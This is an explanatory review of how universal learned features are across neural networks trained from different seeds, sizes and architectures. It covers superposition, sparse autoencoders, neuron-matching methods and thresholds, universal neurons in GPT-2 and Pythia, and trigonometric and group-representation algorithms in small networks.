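# How universal learned features are across random seeds, model sizes and architectures

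## What it means for two networks to share a feature

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the function does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. A number called the seed determines the random initial weights and sometimes the order of the data. Two networks whose training differs only in the seed tend to perform almost equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained one image classifier from four seeds, and all four networks had accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84% on images not used in training.

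Two networks that perform equally well may detect the same properties of their input, related ones, or quite different ones that work just as well. Universality is the degree to which separately trained networks learn the same features or mechanisms, whether the networks differ in seed, size, architecture or training data. It matters a lot for interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by studying their internal workings, because an explanation of one network is not much help with another if the two share little.

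### Neurons, features and superposition

Networks compute in layers. In a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, many of the layers have this form:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the layer's input vector, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b_in and b_out are vectors of constants, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. Each entry of σ(W_in x + b_in) is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. A layer with n neurons has n activations, which are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional activation space with one axis per neuron.

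A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle or a comma in the preceding word. Some features are represented by a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves of one orientation and to little else. The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because of such "polysemantic" neurons, Olah and colleagues equated features with directions in activation space, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. A single neuron is a direction that lies along one axis of that space.

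On this view, a layer's activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W_i is the direction of feature i and x_i is how strongly it is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a linear representation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The features may be complicated functions of the input, and only the step from features to activations has to be linear. They acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and they use a provisional definition.

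Why would a network mix cats and cars in one neuron? A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for a vastly larger number of nearly perpendicular ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to squeeze a vector of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest, as long as all the features were active most of the time. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, the network stored additional ones in directions that were no longer perpendicular. This is superposition: the representation of more features than there are dimensions. It has a price, because one active feature now looks like several others being faintly active. Sparse features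 seldom collide, though, and the ReLU filters out much of the faint noise.

If superposition is common in real networks, neurons are often the wrong things to compare. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover better ones. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an encoder computes

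f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

and a decoder rebuilds the activation vector x as

x ≈ b_d + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Each index i is a latent with two vectors. Its encoder vector, row i of W_e, detects it, and its unit-length decoder vector, d_i, writes it back into activation space. The decoder vectors together form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the sum of the latent activations, so that only a few latents are active on any one input. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent activations. The dictionary is normally much larger than the layer because it is meant to hold all the features the layer represents in superposition. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a 512-neuron layer with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

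An SAE has its own random seed, and researchers must choose its size and sparsity. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore distinguish a latent, which is part of the SAE, from a feature, which is the concept the latent may represent. When latents don't match, the cause may be the networks or the autoencoders.

### The universality claim and its levels

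Li and colleagues asked in 2015 whether networks show "convergent learning". Five years later, Olah and colleagues gave the claim its best-known wording: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.) This was the last of three claims that they labelled speculative and compared to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong.

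"Zoom In" gives thin evidence that different networks learn the same features, and it describes that evidence as anecdotal. Curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with different designs. The paper says that if the strongest form of the claim were true, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". If the claim were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

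The word "analogous" leaves a lot of room. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, separate four things that it could mean:

- **Functional universality:** the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- **Algorithmic universality:** they reach those outputs by the same steps. Two Transformers that both sort strings correctly might still use different sorting algorithms.
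- **Representational universality:** they hold the same information, for example the position of each word in the text.
- **Implementation universality:** individual components do the same specialised job, as when each network has a neuron for French text.

All four come in degrees, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for another. Two networks could agree on every output and hold the same information, yet have no neuron in common. The best-known figure from Gurnee and colleagues, that 1 to 5% of neurons recur across seeds, measures how many components the networks share, not how much information.

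Researchers ask whether the networks differ in seed, size, architecture, data or training method. They assume that a new seed is the smallest of these changes, so agreement across seeds should give a rough upper bound on the agreement to expect across larger changes.

### Why weights cannot be compared entry by entry

The obvious test would be to lay the weights of two networks side by side. It fails even for networks that compute exactly the same function, because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Take a permutation matrix P, which reorders the entries of a vector, and change a layer as follows:

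W_in′ = P W_in,  b_in′ = P b_in,  W_out′ = W_out Pᵀ

Reordering the neurons in a Transformer's feed-forward layer doesn't change its output, as long as each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the layer's basic symmetry. A layer of only 20 neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and there is no reason to expect two runs with random initial weights to settle on the same one. SAEs have this symmetry too. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling an SAE's latents produces a second SAE with different-looking weights and identical features.

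Reordering the units of a network can remove much of its apparent difference from another. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) permuted the units of one image classifier to line up with those of another, independently trained one. They could then move in a straight line between the two sets of weights without a rise in error. Permutations alone often fail for Transformers, which have further symmetries, and Theus and colleagues also needed rotations to find low-error straight paths between independently trained GPT-2 models. Both results make it plausible that the networks as a whole are closely related, but they don't show which individual features match.

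Each layer of a Transformer reads from and adds to a running vector, the residual stream, through weight matrices. One can therefore rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to compensate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a trained language model with 200 million parameters, multiplying a random rotation into every matrix that reads from the stream and its inverse into every matrix that writes to it. The prediction error, originally about 3.02 nats, changed by far less than it does between two training seeds. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so no information is lost, although every coordinate of the stream now means something else.

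Neurons have less of this freedom because the nonlinear function σ acts on each one separately, and in general no later matrix can undo a rotation applied before σ. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call neurons a "privileged basis", meaning that the architecture makes their axes special, which might encourage features to line up with them. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested whether separately trained networks converge on similar axes or only on similar spaces with arbitrary axes. They took pairs of image classifiers, gradually rotated one network's activations away from its own axes, and measured how well its units still matched the other's. The match got steadily worse, even between different architectures, so the axes agree better than chance, though far from perfectly.

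In trained Transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream carry enormous values, even though the choice of coordinates should be arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. One can rotate the stream freely after training, but that doesn't mean training leaves it in a random orientation.

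### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose that model A has two neurons with activations x and y, which are independent and have mean zero and equal variance. Model B also has two neurons:

a = (x + y)/√2,  b = (x − y)/√2

The variance of a equals that of x, and the covariance of x with a is the variance of x divided by √2. Their correlation is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other pairs work out the same way, apart from one sign:

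| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| **y** | 0.71 | −0.71 |

No neuron in either model correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in the other, so their individual neurons match only partly. But A and B represent exactly the same information, since x = (a + b)/√2 and y = (a − b)/√2, and the next layer can absorb this conversion into its weights.

The correlation between two networks' neurons falls as one network mixes more features in each neuron. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that if each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes n features equally, the best correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

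Correlations alone can't show which model has the "real" features, because a and b are uncorrelated with each other, just as x and y are. If x and y follow a bell curve, a and b are also fully independent, and the data give no reason to prefer either description. But if x and y are sparse, meaning each is zero most of the time, the description in terms of x and y needs fewer active terms, because a and b are both active whenever either x or y is. An SAE is trained to find descriptions with few active terms, so if it works, it should find x and y in both models.

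Longon and colleagues tried this on pairs of small networks that had to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two seeds arranged their shared features so differently that nearly every neuron had a best match below 0.5. When they compared SAE latents instead of neurons, agreement rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It fell for the networks with 8 neurons, and they suspect this is because those two networks had kept rather different features. The test favoured SAEs because the true features were sparse by construction and the SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features.

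### Ways of matching

**Maximum activation correlation** is measured by running both networks on the same inputs, correlating every unit of one with every unit of the other, and recording the best match for each. Li and colleagues did this for image classifiers, and Gurnee and colleagues for language models over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The method needs no common coordinates, so it works across architectures. However, one unit can be the best match for many others, which favours large networks. In an example by Khosla and Williams, two small networks with nothing in common both match a larger third network perfectly because it contains a copy of each. Different features can also be highly correlated. Olah and colleagues give the hypothetical example of detectors for fur texture and dog bodies, which would be active on many of the same photographs while computing different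 things.

**Cosine similarity of decoder vectors.** The cosine of the angle between two latents' decoder vectors is 1 if they write in the same direction and 0 if the directions are perpendicular. Computing it requires no further data, but both dictionaries must share an activation space, as they do when two SAEs are trained on one model. The coordinates of two different models need not correspond, so comparing their latents requires first fitting a map from one space to the other. The measure also leaves out the encoder, so two latents may write in the same direction but be active on different inputs.

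*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares SAEs trained on separate seeds of Pythia-70m, a small language model. The decoder vectors of one SAE had close partners in the other, with an average best cosine above 0.9. Yet an SAE from one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant guess would, until McCann applied a single fitted rotation. McCann concludes that the two spaces differ by a random rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the high cosines, because after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best cosine among several thousand unrelated vectors should be roughly 0.2. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the result is better treated as a reason for caution about decoder cosines than as a measurement of how networks differ.

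One-to-one assignment uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity in which no unit appears twice. Paulo and Belrose run it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and they count a feature as shared only if both runs choose the same pair and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. This method prevents many units from matching the same partner, but it also forces a partner on every unit. In the standard example, from Li and colleagues, one network covers the range of human faces with six filters and the other with five, so the sixth filter gets an almost unrelated partner even though both networks cover the same range. Requiring one-to-one pairs may matter little in practice, since Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same shared fraction when they matched each latent to its nearest neighbour instead.

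**Subspace comparison** matches groups of neurons. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) record each neuron's activations over a fixed set of inputs as a vector. Two groups match if every vector in either group lies within a relative distance ε of the space that the other group spans. The definition uses spans because the next layer receives only weighted sums of neurons, and groups with the same span can provide the same sums. The six face filters match the five, and in the two-neuron example the match is perfect. This comparison discards information about the axes, so it can't show whether single neurons correspond.

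A measure that lets networks represent the same subspace with different axes can still give a low similarity score. Li and colleagues concluded that networks share small subspaces but span them with different basis vectors, whereas Wang and colleagues found very low similarity in almost all convolutional layers. Part of the difference may come from Wang and colleagues' stricter test, which excludes any neuron that falls outside the tolerance.

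Superposition is another possible cause. Subspace methods work well in the two-neuron example because it has as many neurons as features. When there are more features than neurons, two networks can compress the same features into spaces that no rotation will align. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect on common measures that compare whole activation spaces. If two networks encode the same n features in m neurons through unrelated random projections, the expected score is about m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two networks that each encode the same thousand features in a hundred neurons would therefore score around 0.1. In the paper's simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them, if the fully matching pairs compressed their features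 more.

### Thresholds and chance

All of these methods measure degrees of similarity, so reporting the percentage of features that two networks share also requires a cut-off. In the two-neuron example, raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.72 reduces the share of neurons in A with a match in B from 100% to zero. Gurnee and colleagues say there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. Paulo and Belrose plot the shared fraction against the cut-off before settling on 0.7, which they use for their headline result that only 30% of features recurred between two SAEs on the language model Llama 3 8B.

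The cut-off also has to be judged against chance, because the best of many candidates will look fairly good even when nothing corresponds. For decoder vectors the sum is easy. In 768 dimensions, the best cosine between a random direction and 32,000 others is only about 0.16, so 0.7 is far beyond luck. Activations are harder, since units in any two language models respond to the same common words and may correlate for that reason alone. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeat their search after replacing the neurons of the second network with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. They subtract this baseline from the real result and average over the other networks:

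excess correlation of neuron i = average over models m of (best correlation with a neuron of m − best correlation with a random mixture in m)

A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation over the baseline is above 0.5. This baseline suits the question of whether the neuron axes are special. It would be a poor guide to shared information, because a feature that the second network spreads over many neurons may correlate about as well with a random mixture of neurons as with any single one, leaving an excess close to zero. Longon and colleagues were concerned instead that a wide, sparse code might match better merely because it is wide and sparse, so they used SAEs with random, untrained weights as their baseline.

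Even with a sound baseline, a percentage of this kind counts every latent equally, so one active in every other sentence adds as much to the total as one active once in a million words.

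## Individual neurons in language models trained from different seeds

Neurons are the easiest units to compare between networks because they are part of the architecture, so researchers don't have to train an SAE first. The earliest comparisons were between image models.

### Precedents in image models

In a convolutional layer of an image classifier, a neuron is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Li and colleagues matched each neuron in one of their four classifiers with the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5. This figure rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Some neurons in the first layer had nearly perfect matches, while the best match for others had a correlation of only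 about 0.3.

A neuron without a counterpart might represent something that the other network lacks or spreads over several neurons. Li and colleagues tested this by training a linear map to predict each neuron from the corresponding layer of the other network, with an L1 penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. On average, the map needed only 4.7 neurons to predict one neuron in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the later layers, it predicted poorly even without the penalty. Its error in the fourth layer was 0.478 with no penalty and 0.488 with the heaviest one, compared with 0.170 and 0.517 in the first layer. Li and colleagues could not fully explain this. The two networks may have different features in their later layers, or the map may have trained poorly.

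*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared eight image models that differed in much more than their seeds. Three were image generators, and the others were classifiers or had learned from unlabelled images or from captions. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images, ran the other models on them, and paired two neurons if each was among the other's five best matches. This typically gave about 50 shared concepts per set of images and models, including colours, outlines and parts of objects.

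These 50 concepts show that some neurons recur across very different models, but not what share of neurons do. The pairing rule also set no minimum correlation, and the method can pick up coincidences. In one picture of a dog, the neurons matched for "tongue" were active where a tongue would normally be, although none was visible.

### Five seeds of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons across five seeds of GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 neurons in 12 layers, and across five seeds of GPT-2 medium, which has 98,304 in 24 layers. They also ran the comparison on Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but was trained on different data. They tested the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of documents.

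"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" correlates every neuron of a reference model with every neuron of the other models, regardless of layer. For two copies of GPT-2 medium, that makes about 9.7 billion pairs. Storing all the activations for two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so the paper keeps running sums and computes the correlations from them at the end.

They then measured how far each neuron's correlation exceeded the baseline of random mixtures. If a neuron's best matches in the other four models have an average correlation of 0.80, and its best matches among the random mixtures average 0.25, the excess is 0.55. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the neuron counts as universal. With the same baseline, a neuron whose best matches average 0.70 would fail. The test is therefore stricter than the plain correlation of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used.

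In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed. That is 1.27%, although the paper prints 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

A neuron with a good counterpart in one seed usually had one in the others too, most often at a similar depth. The low share of universal neurons is therefore apparently not due to the requirement that a neuron match in four other models at once. For the average neuron, the best correlation in the most favourable of the four models was only 0.049 higher than in the least favourable, and for universal neurons the gap was 0.105.

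The high figure for GPT-2 small is harder to explain. It amounts to about 1,530 neurons, more than in GPT-2 medium, which is over twice as large. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't fully explain the result because Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small. Training data can't fully explain it either, since both GPT-2 models were trained on the same data. The researchers left the question open until someone could compare larger models trained from different seeds.

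### Larger models

A partial answer comes from Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They count two neurons as a match if each is the other's most correlated partner, again with no minimum correlation. Using this rule on 10 million tokens, they compared two seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes and at several points in training:

| Pythia size (parameters) | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after 1,000 steps | Matches at the end | Share at the end |
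|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Larger models have more matching neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The number of matches at the end of training grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.68. A model with ten times as many neurons has nearly five times as many matches, so the matching share is about half as large.

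The share of neurons counted as universal depends as much on the counting rule as on the model. For Pythia-160M, Gurnee and colleagues found 1.26% using excess correlation, while a different rule gives 8.6%, nearly seven times as much.

Dravid and colleagues then compared models from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), pairing models of similar size up to about 30 billion parameters and 2 million neurons. The number of matches again grew more slowly than the number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. The trend disappeared in untrained networks and when they shuffled the text positions in one model, so that the correlations compared responses to different text. Shuffling left only about 20 to 100 matches at any size, so the trend must depend on what the models have learned. They found one exception among image models, DINOv3, whose training constrains its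 intermediate representations. It has no clear trend, although its predecessor DINOv2 does.

Pythia-160M had 3,156 neuron matches with a version of itself trained from another seed, and 2,672 with GPT-2, which came from a different developer and was trained on different data. A new seed may be the smallest change researchers can make to a training run, but it alone left more than 90% of the neurons unmatched. Changing nearly everything else as well reduced the remaining matches by only about 15%.

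### What universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons differ from other neurons in ways that don't depend on how neurons were matched between models. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have large weights and a strongly negative input bias, which keeps them inactive on most text. Their inputs are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. The inputs of other neurons usually follow an approximate bell curve.

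To find out what the universal neurons detect, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token as having or lacking some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the neuron's variance the label explains:

variance explained = 1 − [(1 − p) σ²₀ + p σ²₁] / σ²

Here p is the fraction of tokens with the property, σ² is the variance of the neuron's activation over all tokens, and σ²₁ and σ²₀ are its variances over tokens with and without the property. The result is 1 if the label fully determines the activation and 0 if the label explains none of the activation's variance.

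Neurons in the most common family each respond to a single word or part of a word, and are mostly in the first two layers. Some of these respond to a letter of the alphabet and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. GPT-2 medium has universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters. Other neurons respond to the previous token, such as a comma, and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, regardless of what the token is. Syntax neurons respond to plurals, negation or verb forms and occur throughout the network. Topic and context neurons include ones for medical text, places in Canada and non-English text. Topics are difficult to test for automatically, so the tests probably undercount this last family.

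Many universal neurons have near duplicates within the same model, so the 1,253 universal neurons of GPT-2 medium must represent fewer than 1,253 different features. For example, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. But few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights. Duplicates may agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones, or they may compute the same feature with independent errors that average out.

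Dravid and colleagues found that matching neurons in larger models are more selective and respond more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics. In Pythia-6.9B, they ranked functions written in six programming languages by how strongly a single matching neuron responded to them. The top of the ranking was almost exactly the set of JavaScript functions, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, also chosen for its response to JavaScript in other text, scored 0.09. This comparison covers only one neuron of each kind.

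### What universal neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues also used the weights to study neurons' effects on the rest of the network. A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its final residual-stream vector by a matrix W_U, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. If w_out is the vector of a neuron's output weights, the product W_U w_out approximates the neuron's direct effect on every score.

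Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a coherent group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave most others unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a group. Partition neurons raise the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lower those of the other.

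Surprisingly, suppression neurons are more active when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neurons respond when a token from the group is plausible but uncertain, and so help calibrate the prediction.

From about the middle of the network, prediction neurons become increasingly common with depth, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them in the last layers. This pattern appears in all five seeds of GPT-2 medium and largely holds in five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The analysis covered all neurons, not just the universal ones. The two kinds of neurons are therefore concentrated at roughly the same depths across networks, even though few individual neurons match.

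One entropy neuron, in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, has very large output weights but almost no direct effect on the score of any token. It works through layer normalisation, which divides the residual-stream vector by its standard deviation before the model computes the scores. The neuron writes a large value in a direction that W_U maps almost to zero. This increases the standard deviation, so normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector. The scores move closer together, and the model becomes less certain.

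Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron at a series of higher values. The entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They used twenty random neurons from the last two layers as a comparison. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886) and lowers the entropy. GPT-2 small has a similar pair. The networks may not always use the neurons this way, since a higher activation sometimes lowered the entropy.

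### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training. They measured excess correlation on 5 million tokens at 25%, 50% and 75% of the full run:

| Training steps | Universal at a cut-off of 0.6 | Universal at a cut-off of 0.5 | Universal at a cut-off of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
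| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

The share of universal neurons grew slowly during training at every cut-off, and moving the cut-off by 0.1 changed the share far more than 200,000 training steps did. Nandan and colleagues' 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Nandan and colleagues applied the cut-off to each pair of models separately and then averaged the shares, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged the excess across four models before applying the cut-off. Nandan and colleagues also used a twentieth as much text.

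Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the middle of the network. Some of the neurons that dropped out may have changed very little, because a small fall in correlation can take a neuron below the cut-off.

These checkpoints come too late to show when universal neurons first appear, because most of the neurons already existed at 100,000 steps. Dravid and colleagues' Pythia counts start earlier, and the number of matches settles by about 25,000 steps, or roughly 50 billion tokens. In the two largest models, the number is highest at the earliest trained checkpoint they examined. Pythia-160M has 5,192 matches after 1,000 steps, 2,905 after 10,000, and 3,156 at the end. The early number may be higher because both networks have learned little beyond the most common patterns in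 text at that point, and their neurons take on different mixtures of features later.

Universal neurons also seem to matter more than others for the model's predictions. When Nandan and colleagues ablated all universal neurons by setting their activations to zero, the predicted probabilities changed substantially. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer, which fits with the many single-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found there.

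The comparison with other neurons is less clear. Nandan and colleagues write that ablating "all non-universal neurons" had minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean a model can lose about 95% of its feed-forward neurons with hardly any change in its output. That is hard to believe, so they probably ablated a smaller control group.

Dravid and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of this experiment. They ablated the 2,672 neurons of Pythia-160M that match neurons in GPT-2, then compared the effect with ablating five random sets of 2,672 unmatched neurons with the same distribution over layers. Removing the matching neurons damaged the model's predictions much more. However, neither study controlled for the size of the neurons' weights. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, which might explain some of the damage.

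### Different features or the wrong unit?

A low count of universal neurons might mean that the networks have learned different features, or that they have learned the same features but mixed them differently. Dravid and colleagues modeled the second possibility mathematically.

Suppose that two networks represent exactly the same features, and that there are more features than neurons. Take the neuron in each network that represents a certain feature most cleanly. Let s be the variance that the feature contributes to the neuron in the first network, divided by the variance from everything else, and let s′ be the same ratio in the second network. If everything else is unrelated between the two networks, the neurons correlate at

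1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′))

When s and s′ are equal, the correlation is the share of each neuron's variance that comes from the common feature. If the feature accounts for 90% of the variance in each neuron, the two correlate at 0.9. If it accounts for only 20%, they correlate at 0.2 and fall below every cut-off above, even though both networks represent the feature.

How many features get a clean neuron of their own? Dravid and colleagues rank the features by importance and assume that the importance of feature r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. A network with N neurons then chooses how cleanly to represent each feature by maximising

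Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

The logarithm means that making a clean neuron even cleaner brings less and less benefit. The constant κ sets how much clean representation the network can afford per neuron. The solution is

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a limit r₀, and s_r = 0 for the rest

The limit r₀ and the number of features clean enough to produce a match both grow as N^(1/β). They grow more slowly than the number of neurons, which is consistent with the measurements. The exponent of 0.68 for the Pythia seeds corresponds to a β of about 1.5.

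With β = 1.5 and κ = 1, a network as large as GPT-2 medium would have about 870 features clean enough for a correlation above 0.5. That is less than 1% of its neurons, even though the two networks share every feature. Because κ is a free choice, the closeness to the 1,253 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found means little. But the calculation does show that as few as around 1% of neurons can match when two networks have all their features in common. Dravid and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks that shared all their features but mixed them independently, and the number of matches under their matching rule grew as predicted.

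The model assumes that the features are shared, so it can't show that they are. The behaviour of the unmatched neurons is better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that the inputs of these neurons usually follow a bell curve, as a sum of many small independent contributions would. If each network had its own private set of clean features, its unmatched neurons should instead look like the universal ones, which are mostly inactive with occasional strong responses. The bell curve suggests that most unmatched neurons are mixtures of features, and it supports Gurnee and colleagues' view that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

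Matching neurons one to one doesn't show whether the neurons of two networks combine the same features. Li and colleagues tested this more directly with linear maps, which allow a feature to be spread over several neurons. In an image classifier, they found counterparts for many of the previously unmatched neurons in the first two layers, but for very few in the later ones. For language models, Gurnee and colleagues proposed repeating the comparison with a learned dictionary, such as that of an SAE, instead of neurons.

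## Small networks trained on arithmetic and group operations

Nobody has a full list of the features that GPT-2 or Pythia uses, so their unmatched neurons are hard to interpret. Small networks trained on one mathematical task are easier to study because researchers can run them on every possible input, work out the algorithm from the weights, and so compare seeds without an SAE.

### Modular addition

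Modular addition means adding two numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number n, the modulus. With n = 12, as on a clock face, 7 + 9 = 4. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols that don't indicate their size or order, and it scores every possible answer c.

Trained networks often solve this task with trigonometry. They use one or more frequencies, which are whole numbers k, and for each one the algorithm has three steps, with w = 2πk/n:

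1. Place the inputs on a circle, at (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Add the angles, using cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

For 7 + 9 modulo 12 and k = 1, each number is 30° further round the circle than the one before. 7 lies at 210°, or (−0.87, −0.50), and 9 at 270°, or (0, −1). Step 2 gives (−0.50, 0.87), the point at 120°, where 4 lies. 4 therefore scores 1, but 3 and 5 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. On a second circle with k = 5, each number is 150° further round than the one before, and 3 and 5 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 4 a total of 2, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, 2 and 6, total 1.

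### Group composition

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a regular polygon or the reorderings of five objects. Addition modulo n is equivalent to combining rotations of a regular polygon with n corners. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine pairs of elements within various groups. The paper generalises the trigonometric algorithm that earlier work led by Nanda had found in networks trained on modular addition.

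The generalisation uses representations in the mathematical sense. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Irreducible representations are the building blocks that don't split into smaller ones, and every finite group has a fixed list of them. For modular addition, each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation, made of 2 × 2 rotation matrices. In the proposed algorithm, the network stores ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab. For rotations it equals 2 cos w(a+b−c), which is twice the score in step 3.

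Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures (a Transformer and a simpler feed-forward network) on seven groups, with four seeds of each combination. They also trained 50 seeds of the feed-forward network on S₅, the group of the 120 reorderings of five objects. Every network relied on a few irreducible representations, which on average explained at least 93% of the variance in its input and output matrices. The product ρ(ab), which the algorithm needs, explained only 8 to 17% of the variance in the neurons' activations. But in the S₅ network they studied most closely, removing the product for the main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

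The representations learned varied between seeds, as did their number and the order in which they appeared during training. The S₅ networks most often learned the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Some networks learned others as well or instead, but none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers learned fewer representations than feed-forward networks, despite having more parameters.

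Chughtai and colleagues therefore called the evidence for universality mixed. They found support for "weak universality", meaning that all the networks draw on one family of features and circuits, but not for "strong universality", meaning that all of them learn the same members of that family. It might still be possible to catalogue all the features, but each network would contain only some of them.

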